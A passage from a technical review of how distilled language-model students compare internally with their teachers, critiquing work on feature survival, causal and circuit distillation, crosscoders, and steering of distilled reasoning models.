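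A dictionary built from the teacher's states contains only directions that the teacher uses. If the student has developed a feature of its own, the autoencoder will either miss it or express it as a mixture of unrelated teacher features. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge this limitation and suggest training separate autoencoders on the student. The measure can also understate what the student retains. If training rotated an inherited feature into a new direction, the student may still have the information even though the teacher's dictionary no longer picks it up cleanly. CKA ignores rotations of the whole set of states, so the two measures can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

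Faumi and Sumanathilaka also pair the student's layers with the teacher's inconsistently. Their formula pairs the student's layer d with the teacher's layer ⌊11d/5⌋, which gives teacher layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11, but the list printed beside it has 7 and 9 in place of 6 and 8. They use 6 and 8 when they compare how well each layer predicts the next token. For the features, they pair the student's layers 0, 3 and 5 with the teacher's 1, 6 and 11.

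This affects at least one of their conclusions. They report a feature survival of 0.0002 between the student's layer 0 and the teacher's layer 1, and conclude that the features there really diverged. But the student's layer 0 scores 0.339 against the teacher's layer 0, which it was probably copied from, and the cosine similarity of the states rises from 0.184 to 0.989. The near-zero result seems to come from comparing the wrong layers. The student's layer 3 may likewise be more similar to the teacher's layer 7 than to layer 6.

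### A larger pair with inherited layers

Haskins and Adams repeated some of their tests on Llama-3.1-8B and a student with half as many layers, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, without tracing the full circuits. Halving the depth did not hurt performance on number sequences in digits, where the student's logit difference was slightly higher than the teacher's (4.87 against 4.18). But the student relied more on single components. It had eight components whose individual removal reduced the logit difference by at least 20%, while the teacher had two. Removing a component reduced the logit difference by an average of 2.2% in the student and 0.8% in the teacher, a much smaller gap than for GPT-2.

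This pair also has the highest alignment scores in the study, 0.978 on number sequences and 0.981 on short factual questions. Haskins and Adams suggest that four billion parameters may be enough for a task this simple, so the student may have had little need to change its method. But Minitron's developers made it by removing 16 of Llama's 32 layers and then distilling what was left, so it too started with its teacher's components. Calculating the scores on the shortened model before distillation would show how much of the similarity was already there.

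## Training a teacher's circuit into the student

A loss that compares only outputs doesn't constrain how the student computes them. To encourage the student to use the teacher's method, researchers can add a term to the loss that compares part of the two models' internal computation. An early attempt, *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022), trained students to match their teacher's outputs when internal states in both models were replaced with states from another input.

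### Swapping states between sentences

In their illustration, both models fill in the missing word in "I ate some ___". The researchers run both models on "The water ___ solid" and save each model's middle-layer state at "water". They then rerun both models on "I ate some ___", replacing each model's state at "ate" with its saved state. The teacher now answers "pizza" and the student "salad", so training raises the student's score for "pizza".

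There is no correct answer here, since no ordinary sentence would produce this mixture of states. The teacher's probabilities after the swap serve as soft labels all the same:

L(swap) = Σ CE( student's output after the swap, teacher's output after the same swap )

CE is the cross-entropy, and the sum runs over pairs of sentences. Each model receives its own saved state, so the two models' vectors have to affect the answer in the same way but don't have to be similar.

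The idea comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, who use a tiny network to show what swaps add to a comparison of outputs. The network receives two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only when both are true. It computes

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b

h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. That gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

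The intended method stores a in h₁ and b in h₂. One test of this copies h₁ from the run with a = 1 and b = 0, where it is 0.45, into the run with a = 0 and b = 1, where h₂ is 0.5. Both stored values are now true, so the network should answer "true", but the sum is 0.95 and it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail like this. After one training step on a single swap, all 32 succeed, and the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same.

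Wu and colleagues applied this to BERT and a six-layer student initialized with some of BERT's layers. Adding the swap loss to the usual losses lowered the student's perplexity from 15.69 to 13.59 and raised its average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 75.8 to 76.7. They don't report how often the student and teacher agree on new swaps, so these gains are only weak evidence that the student learned the teacher's method.

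In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to follow known programs until they passed every swap in the validation set, but parts of the networks that should have played no role still affected the answers. They fixed this by swapping the states of those parts too and penalising any change in the output.

### Pairing the heads

*Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) starts from a circuit that researchers can already locate in the teacher, and trains the corresponding attention heads in the student to resemble it. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, did not need to know how the teacher did its task. The teachers in *Circuit Distillation* are 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the students are the versions with 1 and 3 billion.

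In one task, the model tracks objects in boxes. After a list such as "The keys are in Box C, the phone is in Box A", it has to complete "Box C contains the". With seven boxes, random guessing is right 14% of the time. In the other task, the model tracks beliefs. Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and the model has to work out what one of them believes about the other's drink, given what each could see.

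Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how an earlier 7-billion-parameter Llama does the box task with 72 heads. Some heads find the queried box's position in the list, and others carry that position to the end of the prompt. "Value fetcher" heads then use the position to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy from 0.66 to 0.82, mainly by strengthening this circuit. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned their box-task teacher on arithmetic, which raised its accuracy from 0.73 to 0.85. Its circuit alone, with every other head's output replaced by its average, scores 0.81. For the belief task, they fine-tuned the teacher on public instruction data and selected the heads whose ablation hurt performance most.

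The next problem is to decide which student head should imitate which teacher head. Wadhwa and colleagues remove one head at a time and compare the damage. If P is a model's accuracy, h a student head and g a teacher head, they calculate

Δ(h) = P(student) − P(student without h)

Δ(g) = P(student) − P(teacher without g)

and pair h with whichever g makes |Δ(h) − Δ(g)| smallest.

The formula for the teacher uses the student's starting accuracy, so P(student) cancels when one drop is subtracted from the other. The rule therefore pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy, rather than heads whose removal lowers accuracy by similar amounts. Suppose the student scores 0.72, or 0.70 without a certain head. The teacher scores 0.85, or 0.83 without one head and 0.71 without another. Removing the first teacher head lowers accuracy by 0.02, the same as removing the student's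 head, but the rule pairs the student's head with the second, whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.14. Measuring each drop from that model's own starting accuracy would avoid this.

The size of the drop in performance when a head is removed doesn't show what that head does. Removing a head that carries the position could cause the same drop as removing one that fetches the object. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing is heuristic.

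The loss combines the teacher's answers with the similarity of the paired heads, measured by CKA:

L = L(task) + λ · Σ ( 1 − CKA(student head, teacher head) )

The sum runs over the pairs, and λ is 0.5. Training changes only the weights of the circuit heads, which make up 11–15% of the student's attention heads, and the key and value weights that the circuit heads share with neighbouring heads.

### Accuracy against the controls

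| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's soft labels, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus matching of whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
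| The same, plus heads paired by ablation | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Matching the heads paired by ablation scores 3 to 5 percentage points higher than training the same heads on answers alone. Random pairing lowers the score by 10 to 15 points and leaves the students worse than they were before any training. So the choice of pairs clearly matters, and not just any extra similarity term would help. But because random pairing does so much harm, doing better than it doesn't show that the ablation rule finds the right pairs.

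Whole-layer matching is a tougher control. It uses the same similarity measure and trains the same weights, but compares each layer's combined attention output with that of a teacher layer at a similar relative depth. Circuit distillation did better in all four cases, though the difference was not statistically significant for the 3B student on beliefs (p = 0.19). The other three p-values range from 0.004 to 0.042. These tests compare two trained students on the same questions, so they don't show whether a fresh training run would produce the same ranking. The accuracies for some controls also differ by up to 0.02 in the paper's appendix, which is not negligible when the differences between methods are this small.

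Students trained only to match the paired heads, without the task term, scored 0.68 and 0.73 on boxes, practically the same as before, and got worse on beliefs.

Circuit distillation changes far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning, but most of its accuracies can be reached without it. When Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned the students directly on the arithmetic data, with no teacher, the students scored 0.77 and 0.83 on boxes, as good as circuit distillation or slightly better. On beliefs, fine-tuning on the teacher's instruction data gave the 3B student 0.66, compared with 0.65 for circuit distillation, but gave the 1B student only 0.58, compared with 0.64. Meta's instruction-tuned versions of the two small models scored 0.65 and 0.69.

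### Whether a mechanism moved

Higher accuracy doesn't show whether the student now works more like its teacher. To check this, Wadhwa and colleagues examined the internals of the 1B student trained on the boxes task, using prompts it had not trained on. They did not run this check for the belief task.

| Measure | Before training | Answers only | Circuit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of paired heads (CKA) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
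| Attention to the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in similarity is the least informative of the three, because similarity was the training target. It shows that the optimisation worked and that the result carries over to new prompts. The change was specific to the paired heads, since the same student heads became no more similar to other teacher heads. But a student can resemble its teacher on this measure without its answers depending on that resemblance.

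Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, demonstrate that gap directly. They translated a teacher's internal states into a student's format and inserted them while the student was solving mathematics problems. A translation trained to match the student's own states as closely as possible could severely disrupt the student's output, whereas one trained on the answers the student then gave raised accuracy considerably. They also used states from the second kind of translation as distillation targets. A student with 1.7 billion parameters then got 40.2% right on AMC, a set of mathematics competition problems, compared with 33.1% after distillation from outputs alone. This makes a good case for judging internal states by their effects, although a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the student follows the teacher's steps.

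Attention to the right object is better evidence, because Wadhwa and colleagues' loss contains no term for where a head attends. It is still not fully independent of the loss, since a value fetcher's output depends on which words it attends to, and the easiest way to imitate that output may be to attend to the same object. The figure also comes from only three pairs of heads, selected because both heads already ranked among the top 20 value fetchers in their respective models.

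Of the three, the rank correlation is the most independent. For each head, the researchers replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a scrambled prompt and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. If that probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the head scores −0.25. They then ranked the student's heads by this score and compared the order with that of the paired teacher heads. Nothing in the loss rewards a head for having a particular effect on the answer, so the rise in correlation from 0.18 to 0.55 suggests that the student's heads took on some of the relative importance of their teacher counterparts. The average effect of the student's heads on the answer also nearly doubled.

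A correlation of 0.55 is only partial agreement, and it is based on just 34 pairs. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.75, which includes the 0.27 that came from training on answers alone. The low starting correlation of 0.18 also suggests that the ablation rule did not find heads with closely matching roles.

Another result is weaker than it sounds, because it measures how much of the student's original circuit remained in use, not how much came from the teacher. Before training, the 20 heads with the largest effects at the end of the prompt all belonged to the circuit to be trained. After circuit distillation, 18 of the top 20 did, compared with 16 after training on answers alone.

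Swapping the outputs of attention heads between two runs would test whether the student uses the teacher's method. Prakash and colleagues used such a swap on Llama to identify the heads that carry positions. One prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer in Boxes A, B and C, and asks about Box C. Another lists a document, a pot and a cross in Boxes X, Y and Z, and asks about Box X. Normally the model should answer "computer" to the first and "document" to the second. If the outputs of the position-carrying heads in the second run are replaced with those from the first, it should answer "cross", the third object in the second list. One could count how often the paired student heads pass this test before training, after training on answers, and after circuit distillation.

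### Training attention and testing something else

*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) keeps the training target and the test further apart. The teacher assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, generating each code one character at a time. The student learns to imitate the teacher's text and also to attend to the same passages as the teacher's most important heads when the teacher chooses a code.

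After training, Saha Roy searches the whole student again for the 40 heads that matter most to each type of choice and copies their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. A score of 1 means that copying these 40 heads restores the original choice as well as copying all the heads would. For choices between similar codes, one student, SmolLM3-3B, scored 0.42 before training, 0.48 to 0.53 after ordinary distillation and 0.77 with the attention target. When Saha Roy built the target from unselected teacher heads, the score stayed between 0.41 and 0.46, so it mattered which teacher heads supplied the target.

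The loss doesn't include the measure that improved. The improvement shows that the choice now depends more on a few heads, which makes the student easier to examine, but those heads may not make the choice the way the teacher does. Saha Roy does not claim that the method copies the teacher's algorithm, and found no gain in coding accuracy. On another type of choice, the trained students' heads attended more to the passages that human coders had marked as evidence. However, deleting those passages weakened the choice only slightly more, if at all, than in ordinary distilled students.

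### Students that could already do some of the task

Circuit distillation requires a known circuit, and researchers have traced circuits for only a few tasks. An incomplete circuit would also give the student an incomplete target.

Wadhwa and colleagues' students had already learned from a great deal of text before distillation. The 1B student started out getting 68% of the box problems right, nearly five times the rate for guessing, and its own circuit heads alone got 65%. Training therefore adjusted a circuit that was already there. Prakash and colleagues' results support this reading, because fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthened the same circuit without any teacher to imitate. When they copied the value fetchers' outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original one, they recovered all of the improvement.

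DistilGPT-2 would be a good model for testing the separate question of whether the method can install a circuit that a student lacks, because it usually gets the recipient of a gift wrong and researchers know how its teacher gets it right. The pairing rule would need to change first, because removing heads from a model that prefers the wrong name reveals little about which heads could help it find the right one. If the student then learned to answer "Mary", and swapping the states of its new name heads between prompts changed the name as it does in GPT-2, that would be much stronger evidence of a transferred mechanism than a rise in similarity.

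## Distilled reasoning models: shared features and the steering of thinking

Circuit distillation requires a circuit that researchers have already traced, which is hard to obtain for a task as varied as competition mathematics. Yet distillation commonly produces small models that solve such problems by writing long solutions. Researchers who study these models usually compare the features of student and teacher, or look at what training changed in the student's weights, and then steer the student to see what a feature or a change does. Steering most reliably affects words such as "wait" and the length of the solution, neither of which is a quantity in the problem.

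### Training on long solutions

DeepSeek trained its smaller models on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, which include false starts, checks and changes of plan before each final answer. One of those models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, learned from 800,000 samples, according to *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026). It began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that could already do a good deal of mathematics, so the weights it inherited are again a possible source of its abilities.

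A distilled student asked how many divisors 196 has can write 196 = 2² × 7², read back the exponents, and multiply 2 + 1 by 2 + 1 to get 9, or it can write something that only looks like such a solution. The smallest of these students, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, does more than imitate the look of a solution at least some of the time. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 23.8% right on AIME 2025, a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing would get 0.1%. DeepSeek released the model shortly before the competition, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers.

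Yu and colleagues then trained this student further by on-policy distillation. At each step, the student writes four solutions to each of 64 problems, the teacher scores them token by token, and training reduces the divergence

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ q(i) · ln( q(i)/p(i) )

where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. Ordinary distillation uses the same formula with the two distributions exchanged. Suppose that after a line of working the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.6 and "So" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.192, and training lowers "Wait" and raises "So".

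Each term in the sum is weighted by the student's probability, so a continuation that the student would almost never produce contributes little, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Yu and colleagues also used only the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. Their procedure therefore mostly shifts probability among continuations the student already produces, which is by itself a reason to expect few new features.

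### One dictionary for several models

A sparse autoencoder trained on the teacher alone can miss features that only the student has, as in the comparison of GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from all the models at once. Researchers run the models on the same text, take each model's state h(m) at the same token, and encode all the states into a single list of feature activations z:

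z = σ( Σₘ W(m)·h(m) + b )

ĥ(m) = D(m)·z

The function σ sets all but a few entries of z to zero. Each column of D(m) is one feature's direction in model m, and ĥ(m) is the crosscoder's reconstruction of that model's state. Training minimises the reconstruction error Σₘ ‖h(m) − ĥ(m)‖².

A feature therefore has one activation per token but a separate direction in every model, and that direction can be long in one model and close to zero in another. For a base model A and a distilled model B, the share of feature j that belongs to B is

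share(j) = ‖d(B, j)‖ / ( ‖d(A, j)‖ + ‖d(B, j)‖ )

where d is the feature's direction in each model. A share of 0.5 means that the models have the feature in common, and a share near 1 means that it is particular to the distilled model. A feature whose direction has length 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the base model gets 0.75.

### Features particular to distilled models

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders with 32,768 features on the middle layers of three distilled DeepSeek models (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), each paired with the Qwen model it started from. For most features, the distilled model's share was near 0.5, meaning that both models in the pair represented the feature about equally. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection and for checking calculations. The distilled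 model's average share was highest in the largest pair, which Baek and Tegmark take as a sign that larger distilled models may develop more features of their own.

That count is uncertain because their training loss also penalised the total length of each feature's directions. Yu and colleagues warn that such a penalty can make shared features look specific to one model.

Baek and Tegmark next zeroed features that were active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" and had a share above 0.5. The scores for those words fell sharply in the distilled models and hardly changed in the base models. The distilled models evidently use these features to produce the words. The contrast with the base models is weaker evidence, because a feature with a share above 0.5 has a longer direction in the distilled model, so deleting it removes more from that model.

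Steering with a single feature made a distilled model produce a long answer to "What is 5-1?", with coins, fingers and a number line. The longer reasoning was no better: the model counted back from 5 all the way to 1 and at one point gave 1 as the answer before returning to 4. Steering with another feature shortened the reasoning. Asked what follows 16, 32, 48, the unsteered model worked out that the numbers rise by 16 but then considered multiplication, while the steered model added 16 and answered 64. Baek and Tegmark show these effects in sample outputs, but don't report how steering affected accuracy over a set of problems.

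### Features that respond to cue words

A feature that seems to represent reflection may respond only to the word "wait". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this in 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. Inserting a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary passages was enough to activate between 45% and 90% of the features.

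In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models tested, 77 of the 100 features responded to the inserted words with one collection of reasoning texts, and 59 did with another. The effect was large for only 46 and 25 features, respectively.

Ma and colleagues used a language model to guess what 248 of the remaining features detected. The model then wrote non-reasoning passages that should activate each feature, and paraphrased real reasoning in ways that should not activate it. None of the 248 features passed this test, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down". The test is strict, because a single feature must activate on reasoning however it is worded, and on nothing else, and the language model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass alone.

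They also give a mathematical reason to expect cue features. In their simplified model, "wait" adds the same direction to the internal state every time, while the reasoning around it varies from text to text and makes small contributions along many directions. Representing each of those contributions adds to the penalty on active features, so keeping the cue and dropping most of the rest gives a lower total loss.

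Baek and Tegmark's ablation could not distinguish a feature for reflecting from a feature for particular words, because it measured the scores of the same words they had used to select the features. Their two printed examples of self-reflection end in "Wait, let" and "But let".

### Three teachers for one student

Yu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a different teacher in each of three runs. The first teacher, JustRL, is the same model after further reinforcement learning, which rewards solutions that reach the right answer. The second teacher is larger and also had reinforcement learning, and the third is larger but did not. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of competition problems, on which the student started at 41.6%.

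| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy afterwards | Share of the teacher's lead recovered | Features the teacher dominates | Student features that changed by under 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 60.5% | 56.6% | 80% | 0 | 98.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 71.1% | 49.4% | 26% | 42 | 99.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 9% | 30 | 99.4% |

Each run had its own crosscoder, trained on three models: the student before distillation, the student after it, and the teacher. A model counts as dominating a feature when it has more than half of the feature's total direction length, adjusted for the models' different widths. The distilled student dominated no features in any run. Distillation also did not raise the student's average share of the teachers' own features, which was 0.19 both before and after.

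The last column gives the percentage of the roughly 15,000 frequently used features whose firing rate (the share of tokens on which a feature is active) changed by less than 20%. Every feature that was active at least ten times in 3 million tokens before distillation was still active afterwards, and no previously inactive feature became active.

The changes that did occur were largest under JustRL and moved the student towards its teacher. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, compared with 34% less often in the teacher. A feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often, compared with 52% more often in the teacher. Features for words at which a solution reflects, hesitates or moves on made up 0.4% of all features but 12% of the 50 that changed most. Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation mainly reweights features that student and teacher already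 share.

None of the three runs is a strong test of that conclusion. The student learned most from JustRL, but JustRL had no features of its own to pass on. The other two teachers had some, but the student learned much less from them, and almost nothing from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The examples of these teacher features that Yu and colleagues print mostly concern things like film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts. Training covered only mathematics, so the student had little use for such features. The student had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before the experiment began, and any features it gained then would count as its own.

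A feature's role can also change greatly while its firing rate stays the same. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry. A feature could be active on a random 45% of sums before training and on exactly the sums that carry afterwards. Its firing rate would not change, although the student would have learned to carry. Yu and colleagues' token-by-token comparison would detect this, and it does show more change than the overall rates. Under JustRL, about 12% of the features active on a typical token differed before and after distillation.

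### The swap readout

Comparing the student before and after training takes some care, because a crosscoder produces one activation per feature for all its models together. Feeding in one version of the student and leaving the other version's input empty does not work. A toy example with one number per model shows why.

Suppose a feature's activation is a weighted sum of the student's states before and after its training, which are 10 and 11. Weights of 1 and 1 give 21, and weights of 3 and −1 give 19. Because the two states are always this similar, training the feature weights hardly favors either set and leaves the difference between the two weights close to its random starting value. But with only the earlier state as input, the first set gives 10 and the second gives 30.

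Yu and colleagues' swap readout puts the same student's state into both student inputs and keeps the teacher's state in place:

z(s) = enc( h(s), h(s), h(teacher) )

In the example, the earlier student now gives 20 with either set of weights, and the later one gives 22. The teacher's contribution is the same both times, so a feature can switch on or off only because the student's state has changed. The readout also works for versions of the student that were not used to train the crosscoder.

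### Imposing a reweighting without changing weights

Yu and colleagues used the readout for a causal test with a different student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and a different teacher, a model with 4 billion parameters. On-policy distillation alone raised the student's score on the competition problems from 9.7% to 17.6%. When the student first trained on 704 of the teacher's correct solutions as a warm-up, then went through on-policy distillation, it reached 22.0%. The crosscoders showed no new features from the warm-up either, but the warm-up had moved many shared features in the same direction that on-policy distillation later did.

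Yu and colleagues tested whether those shifts explain the benefit by adding them to the student that had skipped the warm-up, without changing its weights. At every token, they measured how the warm-up changed the base student's features, converted that change into a direction in the student's internal state, and added it at one middle layer. Accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. When they randomly assigned the same changes to the wrong features as a control, accuracy fell to 15.9%. Subtracting the real change from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%, while subtracting the shuffled change raised it to 23.4%.

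The gain and the loss are both 2.7 percentage points, measured on 100 problems, and their 95% intervals only just exclude zero. The shuffled change was also smaller than the real one, at 4.5% of the size of the internal state compared with 6.2%. Even so, the same numbers on the wrong features did not help, so it matters which features change.

To reweight the features, Yu and colleagues ran the warmed-up student alongside the one they were modifying and recalculated the change for each new token, rather than applying a fixed adjustment. Anything the warmed-up student had computed by the middle layer could therefore enter the other student, as in activation patching. Applying each feature's average change instead, without running a second student, would show whether a fixed adjustment is enough. The test also imposed the changes made by the warm-up, so it provides less evidence about on-policy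 distillation itself.

### What a crosscoder at one layer could miss

Each of these crosscoders reads the residual stream at a single middle layer, after block 14 (counting from 0) in the 28-block students. A student could keep the same features there and learn to combine them differently in later layers. For example, it might already represent the digits of a sum at the middle layer and learn to compute the carry five layers later. The crosscoder would then find nothing new, even though the student had learned a new computation. The choice of layer can matter a great deal, as it did when Satariyan and colleagues patched the carry in their multiplication model.

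The crosscoders also leave some of the variation in the student's states unexplained, about 18% in the runs with three teachers and about 24% in the warm-up experiment. The criterion for new features ignores any that were active fewer than ten times in 3 million tokens, and an intermediate variable for one unusual type of problem might be that rare. Small shifts in shared features may account for all of the 15 percentage points in accuracy that JustRL's student gained, but the causal test did not use this student.

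### Removing thinking from the weights

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, examined the student's weights instead of its features. To get teachers that differ in how much they think aloud, they blended the weights θ of a reasoning model with those of a related model that gives short answers:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)·θ(reasoning) + λ·θ(short)

As λ rises, the blended teacher writes shorter solutions and eventually stops writing out its thinking. Three such pairs of models, A, B and C, each taught three students with at most about 1 billion parameters, for nine combinations in total.

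The students' original weights stayed fixed. Training added to each weight matrix an update ΔW that could use only 16 directions. In students whose teachers still thought aloud, between five and eight of these directions recurred. If V is a matrix with the shared directions as its columns, then

ΔW′ = (I − V·Vᵀ)·ΔW

is the update without anything it writes along them. Applying this to the students of the reasoning models cut words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier rate in all nine combinations, as a count per 1,000 words.

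| Removed from the update | Words kept, pair A | Words kept, pair B | Words kept, pair C | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |
| Shared directions | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 24.7% |
| Random directions | 29% | 4% | 24% | 22.5% |
| Largest directions | 28% | 6% | 11% | 21.0% |
| Directions outside the shared ones | 68% | 51% | 118% | 16.8% |

The random directions come from within the update and hold about as much of its energy (its squared size) as the shared ones. In pair B and for one student in pair C, removing them left between 1.6% and 14% of the words, so this often worked nearly as well as removing the shared directions. The shared directions contain roughly half to three-quarters of the update's energy, and removing that much of what a student has learned will usually disrupt a newly acquired habit. The control in the last row is milder than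 it looks, because it often removed less energy than the shared directions contain. Kim and colleagues therefore claim that the shared directions stand out from the update's largest ones only in pair A and for one other student.

The untrained students had a mean accuracy of 26.9% on these mathematics problems, and no edit to the trained students raised accuracy above that. Training on long solutions had halved the students' accuracy, largely because their own solutions became rambling or repetitive and ran into the length limit. In pairs B and C, removing the shared directions brought accuracy back to within 1.3 points of the untrained student's, so the edit may have done little more than undo the training. These students are poorly suited to studying a computation learned from the teacher, because their answers show no evidence that they learned one.

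Kim and colleagues also tried the reverse edit, taking the shared part of the update from a student that writes out its reasoning and adding it, at double weight, to one that had learned short answers. Reflective words returned in the first 300 words of the solutions in all nine combinations. But the edited students finished only 13.5% of their solutions in pair A and 0.1% in the other two pairs, compared with between 83% and 95% before the edit. Part of this drop was inherited from the students that supplied the update, which finished only 37% of their own solutions.

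One printed example is a problem about the divisors of 196. The student with the inserted directions soon writes "Hmm, okay", later states wrongly that 196 is 2 squared times 49 squared, and repeats that line until it runs out of space. The student that had learned to think aloud answers correctly in 458 tokens when the shared directions are removed. Kim and colleagues picked the problem by a rule that required these outcomes, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

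### Old directions and new mechanisms

If distillation only brings out abilities the student's base model already had, the teacher contributes less to them. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that partly fits this idea. They ran the model on solutions written by its distilled version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, averaged the base model's states from about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of course in a solution, and subtracted its overall average state.

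Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction existed before distillation, but only the distilled model uses it to change course. It doesn't directly raise the score of "wait", which is evidence against it being simply a feature for that word. However, it is active through much of the text whether or not a change of course follows, and random noise also made "wait" somewhat more frequent. Ward and colleagues, who studied only one model, regard the direction as one component of the mechanism for changing course.

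Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to turn base models into reasoning models by steering alone. The base model writes the solution, and wherever the reasoning model would choose a different token, the researchers add one of 5 to 15 directions for behaviours such as checking a result. This recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models when the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% when it was distilled.

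The fairest comparison is between two versions of the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by distillation. The base model scored 61% on 500 mathematics problems. Steering it with directions for the reinforcement learning version raised its score to 81.8%, compared with 95.8% for that version. Steering it with directions for the distilled version raised its score to only 66.4%, compared with 97.5% for the distilled version. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas distillation adds new ones.

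The researchers acknowledge that their method may have failed to find good directions for the distilled models. Writing style may also explain a low recovery. They trained the directions to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, and DeepSeek-R1's style may be further from the base model's own, so a low recovery could reflect unfamiliar prose as well as unfamiliar reasoning. The nearly equal final scores also show that a student of this size can do almost as well without any teacher's solutions.

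Hu and colleagues isolated what distillation changed in the MLPs of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In each layer they kept the base model's MLP and trained a small sparse network T to supply the difference:

MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(student)(x)

When the student ran with the base model's MLPs in place of its own, its long solutions mostly disappeared. Adding T restored their length and typically 50–90% of the gain in accuracy. A language model sorted a sample of T's features by the text that activates them. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and 8.6% concerned reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that distillation may have added more subject knowledge than reasoning technique, though these counts do not measure how much each kind of feature contributes to accuracy.

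These findings are compatible because a new computation can read a direction that already existed in the base model. The features of T are new computations by construction, but they may respond to something the base model already represented. Yu and colleagues' finding of no new features applies to on-policy distillation and a warm-up on 704 solutions, not to training on 800,000. They cite earlier work in which training on solutions from a separate, stronger model did create new features.

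### Steering a style and steering a computation

Hu and colleagues traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of T's features. Removing those features shortened the solutions by more than half and did not reduce accuracy on three of four benchmarks, so the student could reach its answers to most of those problems without the hesitation. The same features were also enough to produce hesitation, so they control a style of writing that researchers can strengthen or weaken while the answers stay largely the same.

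Style can affect computation in a model that reads its own text. Writing "wait" can lead a student model to check a line and find a mistake, so steering towards that word may raise accuracy on hard problems. The gain would come from changing how long the student works, and the steering direction need not represent anything about the problem. A change in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that someone has steered a computation. Kim and colleagues' inserted directions restored the words but not the ability to finish, and Baek and Tegmark's steered model wrote more about 5 − 1 without calculating it any better.

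Steering a computation should change a particular quantity and produce a particular new answer. Suppose a student has written 196 = 2² × 7² and is about to count the divisors. A researcher could also run it on 56 = 2³ × 7¹ and copy only the internal states at the exponent of 7 into the run on 196, leaving the written text unchanged. If the student computes the number of divisors from those states, it should now multiply 2 + 1 by 1 + 1 and output 6, although 196 has 9 divisors and 56 has 8. Adding a direction for "wait" at the same point should instead make it recheck its work and still output 9.

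## How to check a distilled student, and how each test can mislead

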